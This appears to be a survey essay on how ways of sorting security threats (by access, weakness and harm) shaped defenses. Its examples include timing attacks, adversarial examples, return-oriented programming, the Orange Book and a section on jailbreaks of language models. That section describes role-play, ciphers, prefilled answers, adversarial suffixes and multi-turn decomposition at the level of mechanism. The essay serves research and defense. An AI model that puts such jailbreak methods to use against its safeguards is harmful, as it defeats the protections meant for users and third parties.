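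The teaching note *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack* points out that the attack was found 17 years after the protocol was published. It works only if the attacker is a legitimate user. Dolev and Yao had already considered this category of attacker 12 years before the attack was found, but their algorithms tested only whether a message stayed secret, and covered few of the protocols people used to establish identity. An influential method from the late 1980s analyzed what honest participants could believe, and didn't attempt to handle dishonest ones.

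Better tools helped close the gap. Lowe (1996), in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, found the attack with a program that checks a model of the protocol. He then used the program to show that the repaired version was secure in a small system, and proved that this result extends to systems of any size. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, proved the repaired protocol secure with realistic rather than idealized cryptography.

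### Timing attacks

Lowe had conjectured that his repaired protocol was safe except against attacks that exploit the encryption method itself. In December 1995, Kocher told a cryptography mailing list that an attacker could find private keys by measuring how long a computer took to process messages (Kocher 1995, *Announce*).

Kocher explained the method in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*. Many systems compute yˣ mod n, the remainder when yˣ is divided by n, where y comes from the message and x is the private key. A simple program works through the binary digits of x and does an extra multiplication whenever a digit is 1. The time that multiplication takes depends partly on y.

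Suppose the attacker has worked out the first few digits. For each recorded message, they can repeat the calculation up to that point and predict how long the next multiplication would take. If the next digit is 1, messages with a slow predicted multiplication will tend to take longer overall. If it is 0, the program skips the multiplication and the prediction won't match. The attacker then moves on to the next digit, using the same recordings. They can detect a wrong guess because later predictions stop matching too. In a test on an ordinary PC, Kocher used groups of 250 timings, and the correct guess fitted the data better than a wrong one in 88.5% of comparisons.

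The Dolev–Yao model has no clock, and it assumes that only the owner knows a private key. Kocher's attacker can succeed just by listening and timing the replies, which requires less control over the network than the model allows but provides information that the model leaves out. This omission doesn't fully explain why the threat got so little attention. Kocher noted that people already knew timing could leak data, but that intuition suggested the leak would be small. Experts who thought this way underestimated a threat they knew about, and giving it a category might not have changed their minds.

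The defenses came from studying the mechanism. Making every calculation take equally long would work, but is slow and hard to achieve. Random delays only force the attacker to collect more timings. In Kocher's example, delays that vary by about a second raise the number needed from 1,000 to 10 million, but he still considered this defense too weak. He preferred blinding, in which the computer multiplies each input by a secret random number and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker then doesn't know which number the computer is working on, so can't make the predictions.

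### Small changes to images

Machine learning researchers sort attackers partly by how much the attackers know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

A second limit is on what the attacker may change. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel an image by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call an input designed to cause such a mistake an adversarial example. In many later papers, the attacker could make only small changes, defined by the distance between the original input and the altered one.

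A computer stores an image x as a list of d numbers. The attacker adds a list of changes δ, whose size must not exceed a small number ε:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The choice of p determines what counts as small. With p = 2, the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance. As p approaches infinity, it gives the largest change to any single number, written ‖δ‖∞. If color values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 8/255, the attacker can change every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps between dark and bright.

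This rule became part of the defenses themselves. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes adversarial training as a problem with two parts:

minimize over θ the average of [ the maximum, over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The inner part finds the most damaging change allowed for each training image, and the outer part adjusts the model to do better on the altered images. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts this with adding known adversarial examples to the training data, a simpler practice that gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

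In practice, the training program only approximates the worst change, so adversarial training doesn't prove that a model is safe. Methods for certified robustness prove, for one image x at a time, that the model gives the same answer for x + δ as for x for every change δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Wong and Kolter calculated bounds on how far such changes could move a model's outputs, while Lecuyer and colleagues derived guarantees from adding random noise. Both adversarial training and certification require some limit on the attacker, because an attacker who can submit any image could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog.

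*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) measures how adversarial training affects a classifier of small photographs, with ε set to 8/255. The table shows how often the model gave the correct label.

| Training | Unaltered images | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.07% | 2.25% | 42.67% |
| Adversarial | 82.60% | 51.59% | 81.32% |

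Adversarial training helped a great deal against both attacks, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than 10 percentage points. Many other defenses didn't work at all. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) reports that other researchers quickly refuted most papers that proposed defenses.

The rule also influenced which attacks counted. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) advises researchers to state a threat model for each defense, and says that "fair attackers" must follow it exactly. This makes claims testable, but the test excludes attackers who crop the image or draw on it.

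### Objections to the small-change rule

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, inferred roughly the same rules from well over fifty papers. They then looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers won't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down.

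Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to see but usually produces a large δ. Gilmer and colleagues proposed sorting attackers by what they can submit: a change nobody can detect, any change that preserves the content, any input that doesn't look suspicious, any input that carries a required payload (such as a working virus), or anything at all. This still sorts attackers by access, but it bases the limits on the attacker's situation.

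*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) studies possible attacks on a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, the system flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about half of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the model. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a logo or changing how the company's name looked. The researchers couldn't rule out the use of gradients, which show how to adjust each pixel to increase a model's error and which white-box attacks usually depend on. They also looked only at flagged pages, so they would have missed any that fooled the system completely.

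Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% tested on images and 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Experiments on real systems appeared in 20% of the papers. The papers were also inconsistent in how they labeled an attacker's access. Some "white-box" attackers knew the training data and others didn't. One paper used "gray-box" for an attacker who knew everything except the training data.

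Facebook's defenses against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, depend much less on judging content. The system checks whether a script is posting, then whether the account is fake or stolen, then whether the account behaves unlike a normal user's, and it examines the post last. Facebook evidently built defenses around accounts and behavior while many researchers were studying isolated models, which suggests that academic categories had limited influence there.

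Eykholt and colleagues make the strongest claim that threat categories steer which defenses get built. They argue that researchers give attackers too much freedom and defenders too little, and that this has held back practical defenses. In their example, a paper on hiding improper access to health records assumes that a doctor or nurse has white-box access to the hospital's detection model. Anyone with that much access could probably bypass the model. Defenders usually have to protect the model alone, without monitoring users or blocking accounts. All 31 defenses against such attacks in a widely available IBM toolkit either change the model or filter its inputs. This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because a toolkit for testing models would naturally collect defenses of this kind.

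An attacker usually needs several attempts, and these tend to resemble each other. A stateful defense evaluates each request together with earlier ones. Eykholt and colleagues added one that compared each input with the previous 50, and it stopped 93 of 100 white-box attacks and 87 of 100 black-box attacks on the adversarially trained model. Attackers could get around it by sending enough harmless images between attempts, which takes time and may cost money. A white-box attacker with their own copy of the model could also do the trial and error on that copy, where the defense wouldn't detect it.

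Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* after testing deployed systems used by millions of people. Even attackers with full knowledge rarely succeeded on the first attempt, so they recommended that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs.

Cost may also explain why companies don't use robust models. In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one of accuracy A − z. If a fraction p of inputs are attacks and all mistakes cost the same, the two models do equally well when z = A × p. For the classifier in the table, z is about 0.105 and A about 0.93, so attacks would have to exceed about 11% of inputs for the robust model to do better. If each successful attack cost 100 times as much as an ordinary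 mistake, the threshold would fall to about 0.13%. These figures leave out the cost of training and assume that the robust model makes no extra mistakes under attack, which is optimistic given the results above.

### What access outsiders have in practice

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access. White-box attacks of the kind in the image research were possible on 4.1% of participants' systems, and black-box attacks on 34.6%.

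The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could submit. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Share of practitioners allowing this many | Attack papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | n/a |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
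| Unlimited | 15.6% | n/a |
| No answer | 19.1% | n/a |

Most of the attacks needed a number of queries that few practitioners set as their limit. The attacks would also work against the roughly 24% of the sample with a higher limit, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. Grosse and colleagues suggest that attacks may fall in this middle range because researchers try to reduce the number of queries. If so, the cause is competition on a convenient measure, which would have the same effect under any taxonomy. The number of queries is also a poor guide to effort. In a phishing competition that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, the winning pair used 320 queries over 42 days, while a person working alone used 608 but finished in 12 days.

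Participants reported only the access they knew about, so attackers may have more. Most participants worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and the survey left out people who used only tools such as ChatGPT.

### The case for assuming a strong attacker

A stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can, so a defense that stops the stronger one should stop both. A defense that relies on the attacker's ignorance may fail once an attacker learns how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports successful attacks on seven defenses, therefore recommends assuming that attackers know the model's design and training method and can query it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may reasonably assume perfect knowledge, but argue that companies should give priority to more common threats.

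Information about a secret model can leak. Eykholt and colleagues themselves report that the email security company Proofpoint included its model's scores in email headers. Researchers used the scores to train a copy of the model, then attacked the copy to find emails that would get past the original.

But the attacker in the image research knows everything about the model and still can't crop the picture. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 will hold however clever attackers become, but it doesn't cover larger changes. Similarly, the proof for Lowe's repaired protocol remained valid after Kocher's discovery, even though a computer running the protocol might still leak its private key through timing.

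### Access to language models

Both the 2025 NIST taxonomy and the 2025 survey by Hong and colleagues use access to sort attacks on language models. Three levels matter most in practice:

- Through a public interface, the attacker sends messages and reads the replies. The company can filter both, keep records and ban accounts.
- With fine-tuning access, the attacker supplies examples and the company trains a customized version of the model on them. The attacker may be able to weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but the company can still inspect the examples and monitor how people use the result.
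- With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters and run it on their own hardware. The attacker can compute gradients, retrain the model and leave out any filters. The developer can't see any of this or withdraw the copies.

Sorting threats this way shows which defenses are possible. Banning accounts makes sense for a public interface but does nothing about a downloaded model. For open weights, developers have to rely mainly on what they do before release.

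The label "public interface" doesn't specify how many accounts the attacker has, how many requests they make, or over what period. Someone who asks a single forbidden question has the same access as someone who asks a hundred innocent-looking ones over a month. The Dolev–Yao model was more general in this respect, since its attacker could take part in any number of conversations. Lowe's attack needed two simultaneous conversations, each of which looked normal to the honest participant.

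The detector that Eykholt and colleagues tested wouldn't solve this problem for language models. It works because attempts to fool an image classifier are nearly identical to one another, whereas questions that add up to something harmful may have few words in common. Keeping a separate history for each account would also miss an attacker who spreads the questions over several accounts.

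## Sorting threats by the weakness they exploit

Defenders can learn from an access label such as "remote outsider" whom to keep out, but not which flaw the outsider would use. Programmers have to identify a flaw before they can fix it, and it helps them to know where else the same mistake is likely to occur. In the 1970s, two research projects in California tried to sort the flaws in operating systems, the software that controls a computer's memory, files and devices.

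### Early lists of flaws

The RISOS project (Research in Secured Operating Systems) at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory studied three systems. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin et al., 1976) presented the project's taxonomy as a sentence with five blanks: the class of user, the class of flaw, the resource the flaw exposes, the method and the resulting harm. In the paper's example, an ordinary user exploits a flaw in the operating system to reach information, and reads it by "scavenging", or searching through data that other programs left behind.

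Abbott and colleagues named six classes of flaw, including weak physical protection, careless staff and faulty hardware. They subdivided only the operating-system class, because that was the subject of their report. It had seven parts:

- Incomplete parameter validation: the system doesn't fully check a value that a user's program gives it.
- Inconsistent parameter validation: two parts of the system apply different checks to the same data.
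- Implicit sharing of confidential data: the system leaves one user's information where another can read it.
- Asynchronous validation: the system checks a value, but another program changes it before the system uses it.
- Inadequate identification, authorization or authentication: the system doesn't properly establish who a user is or what they may do.
- Violable prohibition or limit: the system has a rule but doesn't enforce it.
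- Exploitable logic error: any other programming mistake that an attacker can use.

The Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California aimed to make security evaluation depend less on the skill of individual experts, according to its final report, *Protection Analysis* (1978). The researchers collected more than 100 errors from six operating systems and eventually sorted them into four broad categories. They hoped to turn the errors into abstract patterns that a program could search for.

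These categories failed to produce the defense they were meant for, and the reason was technical. *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a later taxonomy of programming errors, attributes the failure to the procedure for deriving the patterns, which was not comprehensive. The project never published its database, which no longer exists, and researchers turned from finding flaws to designing systems without them.

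In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) sorted 50 published flaws by how, when and where each entered the system. They wrote that a taxonomy is "not simply a neutral structure", because it determines what data people record. They also expected the results to affect budgets. If most flaws are accidental, a company should spend more on code review and testing. If insiders plant most of the serious ones, it may do better to hire more trustworthy programmers and invest in virus detection.

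Of the 50 flaws, 22 entered during requirements or design, 15 in the source code and 9 while the system was in operation. The other four entered in compiled code or during maintenance. Landwehr and colleagues suggested that such data, if representative, might justify more attention to checking parameters early in development. But they warned against drawing that conclusion from their own cases, which were old, mostly from operating systems and not randomly sampled.

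### One flaw in several classes

In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996), Bishop and Bailey objected that existing taxonomies could place one security flaw in several classes. They wanted each flaw to have exactly one position, as each species does in biological classification.

Suppose a program sets aside space for a 100-character name, and a user enters 150 characters. In Landwehr and colleagues' scheme, this could be a validation error, because the program didn't check the length of the input, or a boundary condition error, because it exceeded a storage limit. The first label suggests adding a check wherever the program accepts input, while the second suggests enforcing the limit wherever it writes to memory. Landwehr and colleagues similarly acknowledged that failures to check a user's identity could perhaps count as validation errors, but kept them separate because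 they were so common.

In *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, Bishop (1999) proposed breaking each flaw into "primitive conditions", the small facts that must all be true for the flaw to exist. In the paper's example, the flaw exists only if the program accepts 150 characters and nothing stops it from writing past the 100th. Removing either condition removes the flaw. Bishop hypothesized that preventing such conditions would also prevent undiscovered flaws. In *Tree Approach to Vulnerability Classification*, Engle, Whalen and colleagues (2006) arranged the conditions in trees, so that a flaw could belong to several classes without ambiguity.

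### The Common Weakness Enumeration

The list industry uses today is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by MITRE, the nonprofit that also runs ATT&CK. It grew out of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalog in which each entry identifies one publicly known flaw in a particular product. A CWE entry describes a type of mistake that can occur in many products.

The people who proposed the list wanted it to influence defenses. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* argued that companies building code-checking tools needed an up-to-date classification to decide what the tools should look for. *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* aimed to help "shape and mature" the code-checking industry. MITRE also ranks the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), which drew on 39,080 CVE records, recommends using the root causes of flaws to guide investments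 and policies. These documents show that MITRE intended to steer defenses, but not how far it succeeded.

The mistake in the 100-character example is an out-of-bounds write, which ranked fifth in the 2025 list, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* (2025). RISOS had a category for unchecked input in 1976, so programmers still make this kind of mistake half a century after researchers named it. The defenses built since then show how much it matters which part of an attack a category describes.

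### Code injection

When a program calls a function, it stores a return address, where the processor will continue once the function finishes. The program keeps this address in a region of memory called the stack, often near data supplied by users. If the program copies more data into a space than the space can hold, the excess can overwrite the return address.

*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) divides an attack on a program into two tasks. The attacker has to divert the program from its normal course and then make it do something useful to the attacker. In the classic version, called code injection, one long input does both, because it contains the attacker's own instructions and a new return address that points to them.

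Stack canaries make the first task harder. The program puts a secret value next to the return address and checks it before the function returns. An overflow that reaches the address usually changes the secret value too, in which case the program stops. A tool called StackGuard introduced this defense in 1998, and by 2000 attackers had published ways around it. Canaries also offer little protection against other bugs that let an attacker divert a program, such as overflows outside the stack.

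Another defense, called W⊕X ("write xor execute"), targets the second task. It lets a program write to a region of memory or run code from it, but not both. The attacker's instructions arrive as data, so they end up in writable memory and the processor won't run them. Intel and AMD changed their processors to support W⊕X, and Windows, Mac OS X, Linux and OpenBSD adopted it.

Under W⊕X, the processor treats code as safe if it is in a region of memory the program can't write to, regardless of what the code does.

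### Attacks built from existing code

In 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer pointed out that attackers could change the return address to point to a function already in memory instead of supplying their own code. The usual target was libc, a standard library that nearly every Unix program loads, so this became known as a return-into-libc attack. Solar Designer also wrote an early patch that stopped programs from running code on the stack, a defense that this attack gets around.

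Shacham showed in 2007 that attackers didn't need whole functions either. The method, return-oriented programming, works as follows:

1. The attacker searches a library for short sequences, often only two or three instructions long, that end with an instruction to return.
2. The attacker combines these sequences into "gadgets", each of which does a small job, such as loading a number or choosing between two next steps.
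3. The attacker uses an overflow to write the addresses of the sequences onto the stack in the desired order.
4. The processor jumps to the first sequence. The return at its end sends the processor to the next address on the stack, and so on down the list.

Some of the sequences were not intended by any programmer or compiler. Shacham compares code for Intel's x86 processors to English printed without spaces, where a reader who starts at a different letter can find "dress" inside "address". Similarly, a processor that starts reading one byte late will find different instructions. Shacham found thousands of usable sequences in one version of libc, and a small selection was enough to perform any computation.

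*Return-Oriented Programming*, by Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, reports the same result on SPARC, a very different processor whose instructions all have the same length and fixed starting points. The attack therefore doesn't require accidental instructions, though they make it easier.

W⊕X doesn't stop this because the processor runs only fragments of legitimate libraries, in memory that the system has marked as executable. The attacker supplies only a list of addresses, which is data. The harm comes from the order in which the fragments run, which W⊕X doesn't check. Roemer and colleagues criticized the "flawed, but pervasive, assumption" that keeping out malicious code is enough to prevent malicious computation.

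### Why companies adopted W⊕X anyway

Defenders seem to have underestimated attacks that contained no malicious code, rather than overlooking them because they were thinking about "malicious code". Return-into-libc attacks had been public for years when companies adopted W⊕X. Shacham, one of the people who discovered return-oriented programming, writes that defenders considered these attacks weaker than code injection for two reasons. They believed that an attacker could call one function after another but couldn't make the program branch or loop, and that they could limit the attacker further by removing dangerous functions from libc.

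Roemer and colleagues were less certain. They suggested that defenders may have had these reasons, or may just have wanted to make attacks harder. In either case, defenders had a name for the attack but underestimated it. A better list of threats wouldn't have corrected their estimate, though more research on the attack might have.

Known attacks could already defeat W⊕X on most systems. In 1999 McDonald described an attack that first reuses existing code to change the permissions on a region of memory, then runs injected code there. Roemer and colleagues concede that their technique therefore mattered in practice only where nobody could change the permissions, as on the iPhone and one model of voting machine.

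Categories may still have had some influence. The name "return-into-libc" refers to a particular library, and one proposed remedy was to remove functions from that library. After return-oriented programming appeared in 2007, several research groups proposed defenses that depended on its use of return instructions, and in 2010 Checkoway and colleagues published a version that used none. In both cases, defenders concentrated on a feature of the published attacks that attackers could do without. The name may have encouraged the focus on return instructions, but they are also easy for software to monitor.

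The table lists what each defense takes away from the attacker, and how Roemer and colleagues say attackers can get around it.

| Defense | What the attacker loses | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | Unnoticed changes to the return address | Overflows elsewhere, and known ways around the check |
| W⊕X | The ability to run injected code | Reusing existing code |
| Removing functions from libc | Convenient functions to call | Return-oriented programming |
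| Monitoring return instructions | The usual way to link fragments | Linking fragments without returns |
| Random memory layout | Knowledge of where code is | Guessing repeatedly, or finding a leaked address |

Random memory layout, the last defense in the table, interferes with injected and reused code equally, because the attacker usually needs to know addresses in either case. Roemer and colleagues note that if the randomization works, it makes no difference whether the system also has W⊕X.

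### Fixing the shared cause

All these attacks begin when a program accesses memory it shouldn't, and they succeed by sending the program somewhere its programmers never intended. Defenses against either step don't depend on where the attacker's instructions come from.

Control-flow integrity addresses the second step. It checks each jump or return against a list of its permitted destinations and stops the program if the destination isn't on the list. It would block a chain of harmless fragments for the same reason it blocks injected code. Researchers had published versions of it by 2006, before Shacham described return-oriented programming, so its designers didn't need to anticipate that attack.

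Roemer and colleagues wrote that such systems can provably prevent an attacker from hijacking a program's path, with a slowdown that many applications could probably accept. The guarantee covers only the path, so an attacker who can overwrite memory may still change a stored value, such as a flag that marks a user as an administrator. The program will then take a permitted path to a harmful result.

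Memory-safe languages address the first step. In Java or Rust, the language normally prevents a program from writing past the end of the space set aside for data. In the example with the 150-character name, the program would reject the extra characters or stop, and the return address would stay intact. The same protection covers the administrator flag. Memory safety doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes, including the top three weaknesses in MITRE's 2025 ranking, one of which is SQL injection, where an attacker inserts commands into a database query.

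Describing the problem as unsafe memory access leads to broader defenses than describing it as malicious code. But memory-safe languages existed long before W⊕X, and the software industry kept using C and C++, which allow unsafe memory access. Cost probably explains much of this. A company can turn on W⊕X for most existing programs without changing them, while switching to a memory-safe language means rewriting code, which is expensive.

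### Weaknesses in language models

In November 2024, MITRE (2024) added a CWE entry for language models, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The name implies that a program should make text harmless before passing it to the model, as programs do with text they send to a database. That is harder with a language model, which doesn't separate instructions from data. The name also fits poorly when every input is harmless by itself, because there is nothing to neutralize.

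Researchers have looked for the causes of jailbreaks in how developers train models. A model first learns from a huge body of text. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons this second stage can fail.

The first weakness is competing objectives, where the model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to refuse. An attacker can present a harmful request as a lesson, or tell the model to play a character with no ethical limits. The second is mismatched generalization, where the model learned a skill in pretraining that safety training didn't cover. For example, a model may be able to read a simple cipher or a rare language, yet fail to refuse a harmful request written in one.

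*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) built on this work by adding a third weakness, lack of robustness. In a model with this weakness, a small change to a request, such as a string of meaningless characters at the end, can change whether the model refuses. A fourth category, mixed attacks, combines techniques from at least two of the other groups.

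Their scheme links some weaknesses directly to defenses. If an attacker hides a request in a cipher, the company can check both the prompt and the model's answer. If an attacker can write the first few words of the answer, such as "Sure! Here is how", the model will often go on to comply. Checking the prompt does little against this attack, so Peláez-González and colleagues advise companies not to let users write any part of the answer, although this advice doesn't help with a downloaded model.

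Defenses also influence which categories researchers choose. Peláez-González and colleagues considered sorting robustness attacks by how the attacker searches for a successful prompt, but decided against it because defenses against particular search methods are harder to build. Someone who later compared their categories with the available defenses would find a close match, partly because the researchers chose the categories with defenses in mind.

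Peláez-González and colleagues also report that robustness attacks are the most studied kind of jailbreak, and attribute this to the earlier research on images and text classifiers that such attacks build on. This suggests that researchers preferred a problem they already had methods for. But the taxonomy exposed a gap. Peláez-González and colleagues knew of no attack that exploited competing objectives through images, and they recommended research on such attacks.

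### Several labels for one attack

In their survey of prompt-based attacks, Hong and colleagues let an attack carry several labels, because a single label could hide a combination of techniques. For example, the attack DRA splits up a harmful request and disguises its purpose, so it gets labels for decomposition, concealing intent and exploiting a weakness in the model's behavior. A defender who looks up any of these labels will find DRA. Allowing several labels answers much of Bishop and Bailey's objection, at least for a catalog that people use to look up attacks.

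The difficulty returns when researchers compare results. To see which kinds of attack worked best, Hong and colleagues put each of their 20 attacks into only one of five groups. The rankings depended on single attacks. Attacks that disguise the wording of a request led by 2.3 percentage points against models that the attacker could reach only through a public interface, but trailed by 1.7 without one attack, CodeChameleon. Attacks that use another language model to improve the prompt led by 3.9 points against models the researchers ran themselves, but trailed by 2.0 without GPTFUZZER. A funder who used the original rankings to set priorities might be responding to one successful attack in each group.

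Adding a label for a threat doesn't ensure that anyone tests for it. Hong and colleagues have a category for attacks that spread a harmful aim over several harmless-looking messages, and they note that checking one message at a time isn't enough against them. But they tested only single turns, because their software doesn't yet support longer conversations. The threat had a name, a description and published examples but no testing tool, which fits the explanation that researchers study what they can easily measure.

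A threat can also seem to fit a category's label but fall outside its definition. Hong and colleagues define decomposition as splitting a malicious request into innocent parts that the model later recombines. The model therefore processes the complete request at some point, and a defense could catch it there. In compositional misuse, the attacker combines the answers privately, so the model never processes the complete request. Someone who saw the decomposition label might assume that the catalog, and any defense tested against it, covered both attacks.

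Labels also don't show which features an attack needs. "Code injection" accurately described the early memory attacks, but it turned out that attacks could work without injecting code. Hong and colleagues make a related point when they caution that taxonomy labels "alone do not establish causality". To find out which features a jailbreak needs, researchers could remove one at a time, such as the cipher or the fictional character, and check whether the attack still works. If it does, a defense that looks for that feature will probably fail once attackers drop it.

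## Sorting threats by the harm they cause

An engineer who finds an out-of-bounds write knows what to repair, but not how urgent the repair is. That depends on what an intruder could do with the flaw. Whoever sorts threats by harm has to decide which kinds of damage matter most. The US Defense Department made that decision for the computer industry in 1983, when it published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which engineers called the Orange Book because of its cover.

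### Why secrecy came first

In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. By 1970 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to plan ordinary cargo flights and an occasional secret mission on the same mainframes, although some users had no security clearance. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner, who worked on the problem at the time, writes that a government task force had just concluded that existing technology couldn't protect secrets in such a system.

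A second panel reported in 1972 that the lack of secure shared systems was costing the Air Force $100 million a year. It also found that teams of testers who tried to break into existing systems had succeeded every time (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997).

The military was particularly worried about secrets reaching people without clearance. The Department of Defense (1985) wrote that its criteria should show manufacturers which security features to build, "with particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data".

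Other harms got less attention. Schaefer, who was chief scientist at the center that wrote the criteria, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* having to explain to military agencies why the criteria had no explicit requirements against denial of service. Keeping systems running under attack was still largely a research problem, and researchers had shown that popular methods for making systems reliable also created ways to leak secrets. If the criteria had put availability first, they might have required those methods.

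### The Bell–LaPadula rules

The Orange Book drew on a mathematical definition of secrecy that David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at MITRE in the 1970s. Their model divides a system into subjects, which are users and the programs running on their behalf, and objects, such as files. Each has a level: unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret. Two rules apply to everyone:

- No read up: a subject can read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's.
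- No write down: a subject that is reading one object can write to another only if the second object's level is at least as high as the first's. Bell and LaPadula called this the *-property, or "star property".

The first rule follows the ordinary practice for paper documents, and the second deals with a danger specific to computers. Suppose a general with top-secret clearance runs a calendar program that a spy has altered. The program has the general's clearance, so it can read top-secret files, and without the second rule it could copy them into an unclassified file for the spy to open later. The rule makes the system block the copy, even if nobody has inspected the program and found that it is malicious.

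Bell and LaPadula also included discretionary permissions, which let users decide who else may open their files, within the limits of the two mandatory rules. They then proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every permitted change preserves the rules, a result they called the Basic Security Theorem. An evaluator therefore has to check each kind of change, but not every sequence of changes. Designers hoped to put all of the access checks into a security kernel, a small core of the operating system that every request must pass through.

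Real systems needed exceptions. A program that manages a shared printer may have to read top-secret documents and also send unclassified ones to the print queue, which breaks the second rule. Designers called such programs "trusted subjects" and had to verify each one separately.

Information could also leak through covert channels, which are features that nobody intended for communication. For example, many systems stop anyone from changing a file while someone else is reading it. A top-secret program can open and close an unclassified file in a pattern, and an uncleared program can detect the pattern by repeatedly trying to write to the file. Each refusal is a 1 and each success is a 0. Developers found that they could slow these leaks but couldn't remove them all.

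The model was also narrow. Its two rules protected secrets from disclosure but did little to keep them accurate. They allowed an uncleared program to write false data into a top-secret file, because information would only be moving upward. Only the discretionary permissions would prevent this.

### The classes and what vendors built

The Orange Book had seven classes, from D to A1. The National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991) summarizes their requirements, and Lipner gives the number of evaluations that vendors completed from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same product.

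| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (for systems that fail the higher classes) | n/a |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of security events | 32 |
| B1 | Labels on data, with mandatory rules for access | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the rules, applied to the whole system, and attention to covert channels | 6 |
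| B3 | A core that checks every access and is small enough to analyze and test | 5 |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with formal verification of the design | 4 |

For A1 "verification", developers had to prove mathematically that a specification of the system obeyed the security model, but not that the program matched the specification. The computer scientists Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, who worked on one of the early secure systems, defended it, arguing that proofs about the code would be worthless if the specification was wrong. An early draft included a class A2 for proofs about the code, but it was dropped because nobody could yet meet it.

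Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to earn an A1 rating, in 1985. Its kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and the trusted programs outside it had about 10,000 more. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a security kernel for its VAX computers. Its engineers kept the development machine in a locked room inside a locked laboratory so that a spy couldn't plant a hidden way in.

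Lipner reports that evaluators demanded detailed design documents even for the lower classes, where the Orange Book required little, and that vendors hired contractors to write them. Developers didn't use these documents to build the products. The National Research Council complained that the process gave vendors "no incentive or reward" for protections beyond the listed requirements.

Some companies chose not to meet a requirement. IBM's RACF, which the first draft had named as an example of C2, received only C1. Lipner recalls that it did not clear old data from reused storage, while Schaefer recalls that customers could turn off its record of security events. Both say IBM was concerned about performance.

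### Clark and Wilson's case for integrity

In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that research had concentrated on secrecy because the military wanted it, at the expense of integrity, which businesses needed more. The main threats they considered were fraud and error. A company can lose money when an employee alters a record, even if no outsider sees the record.

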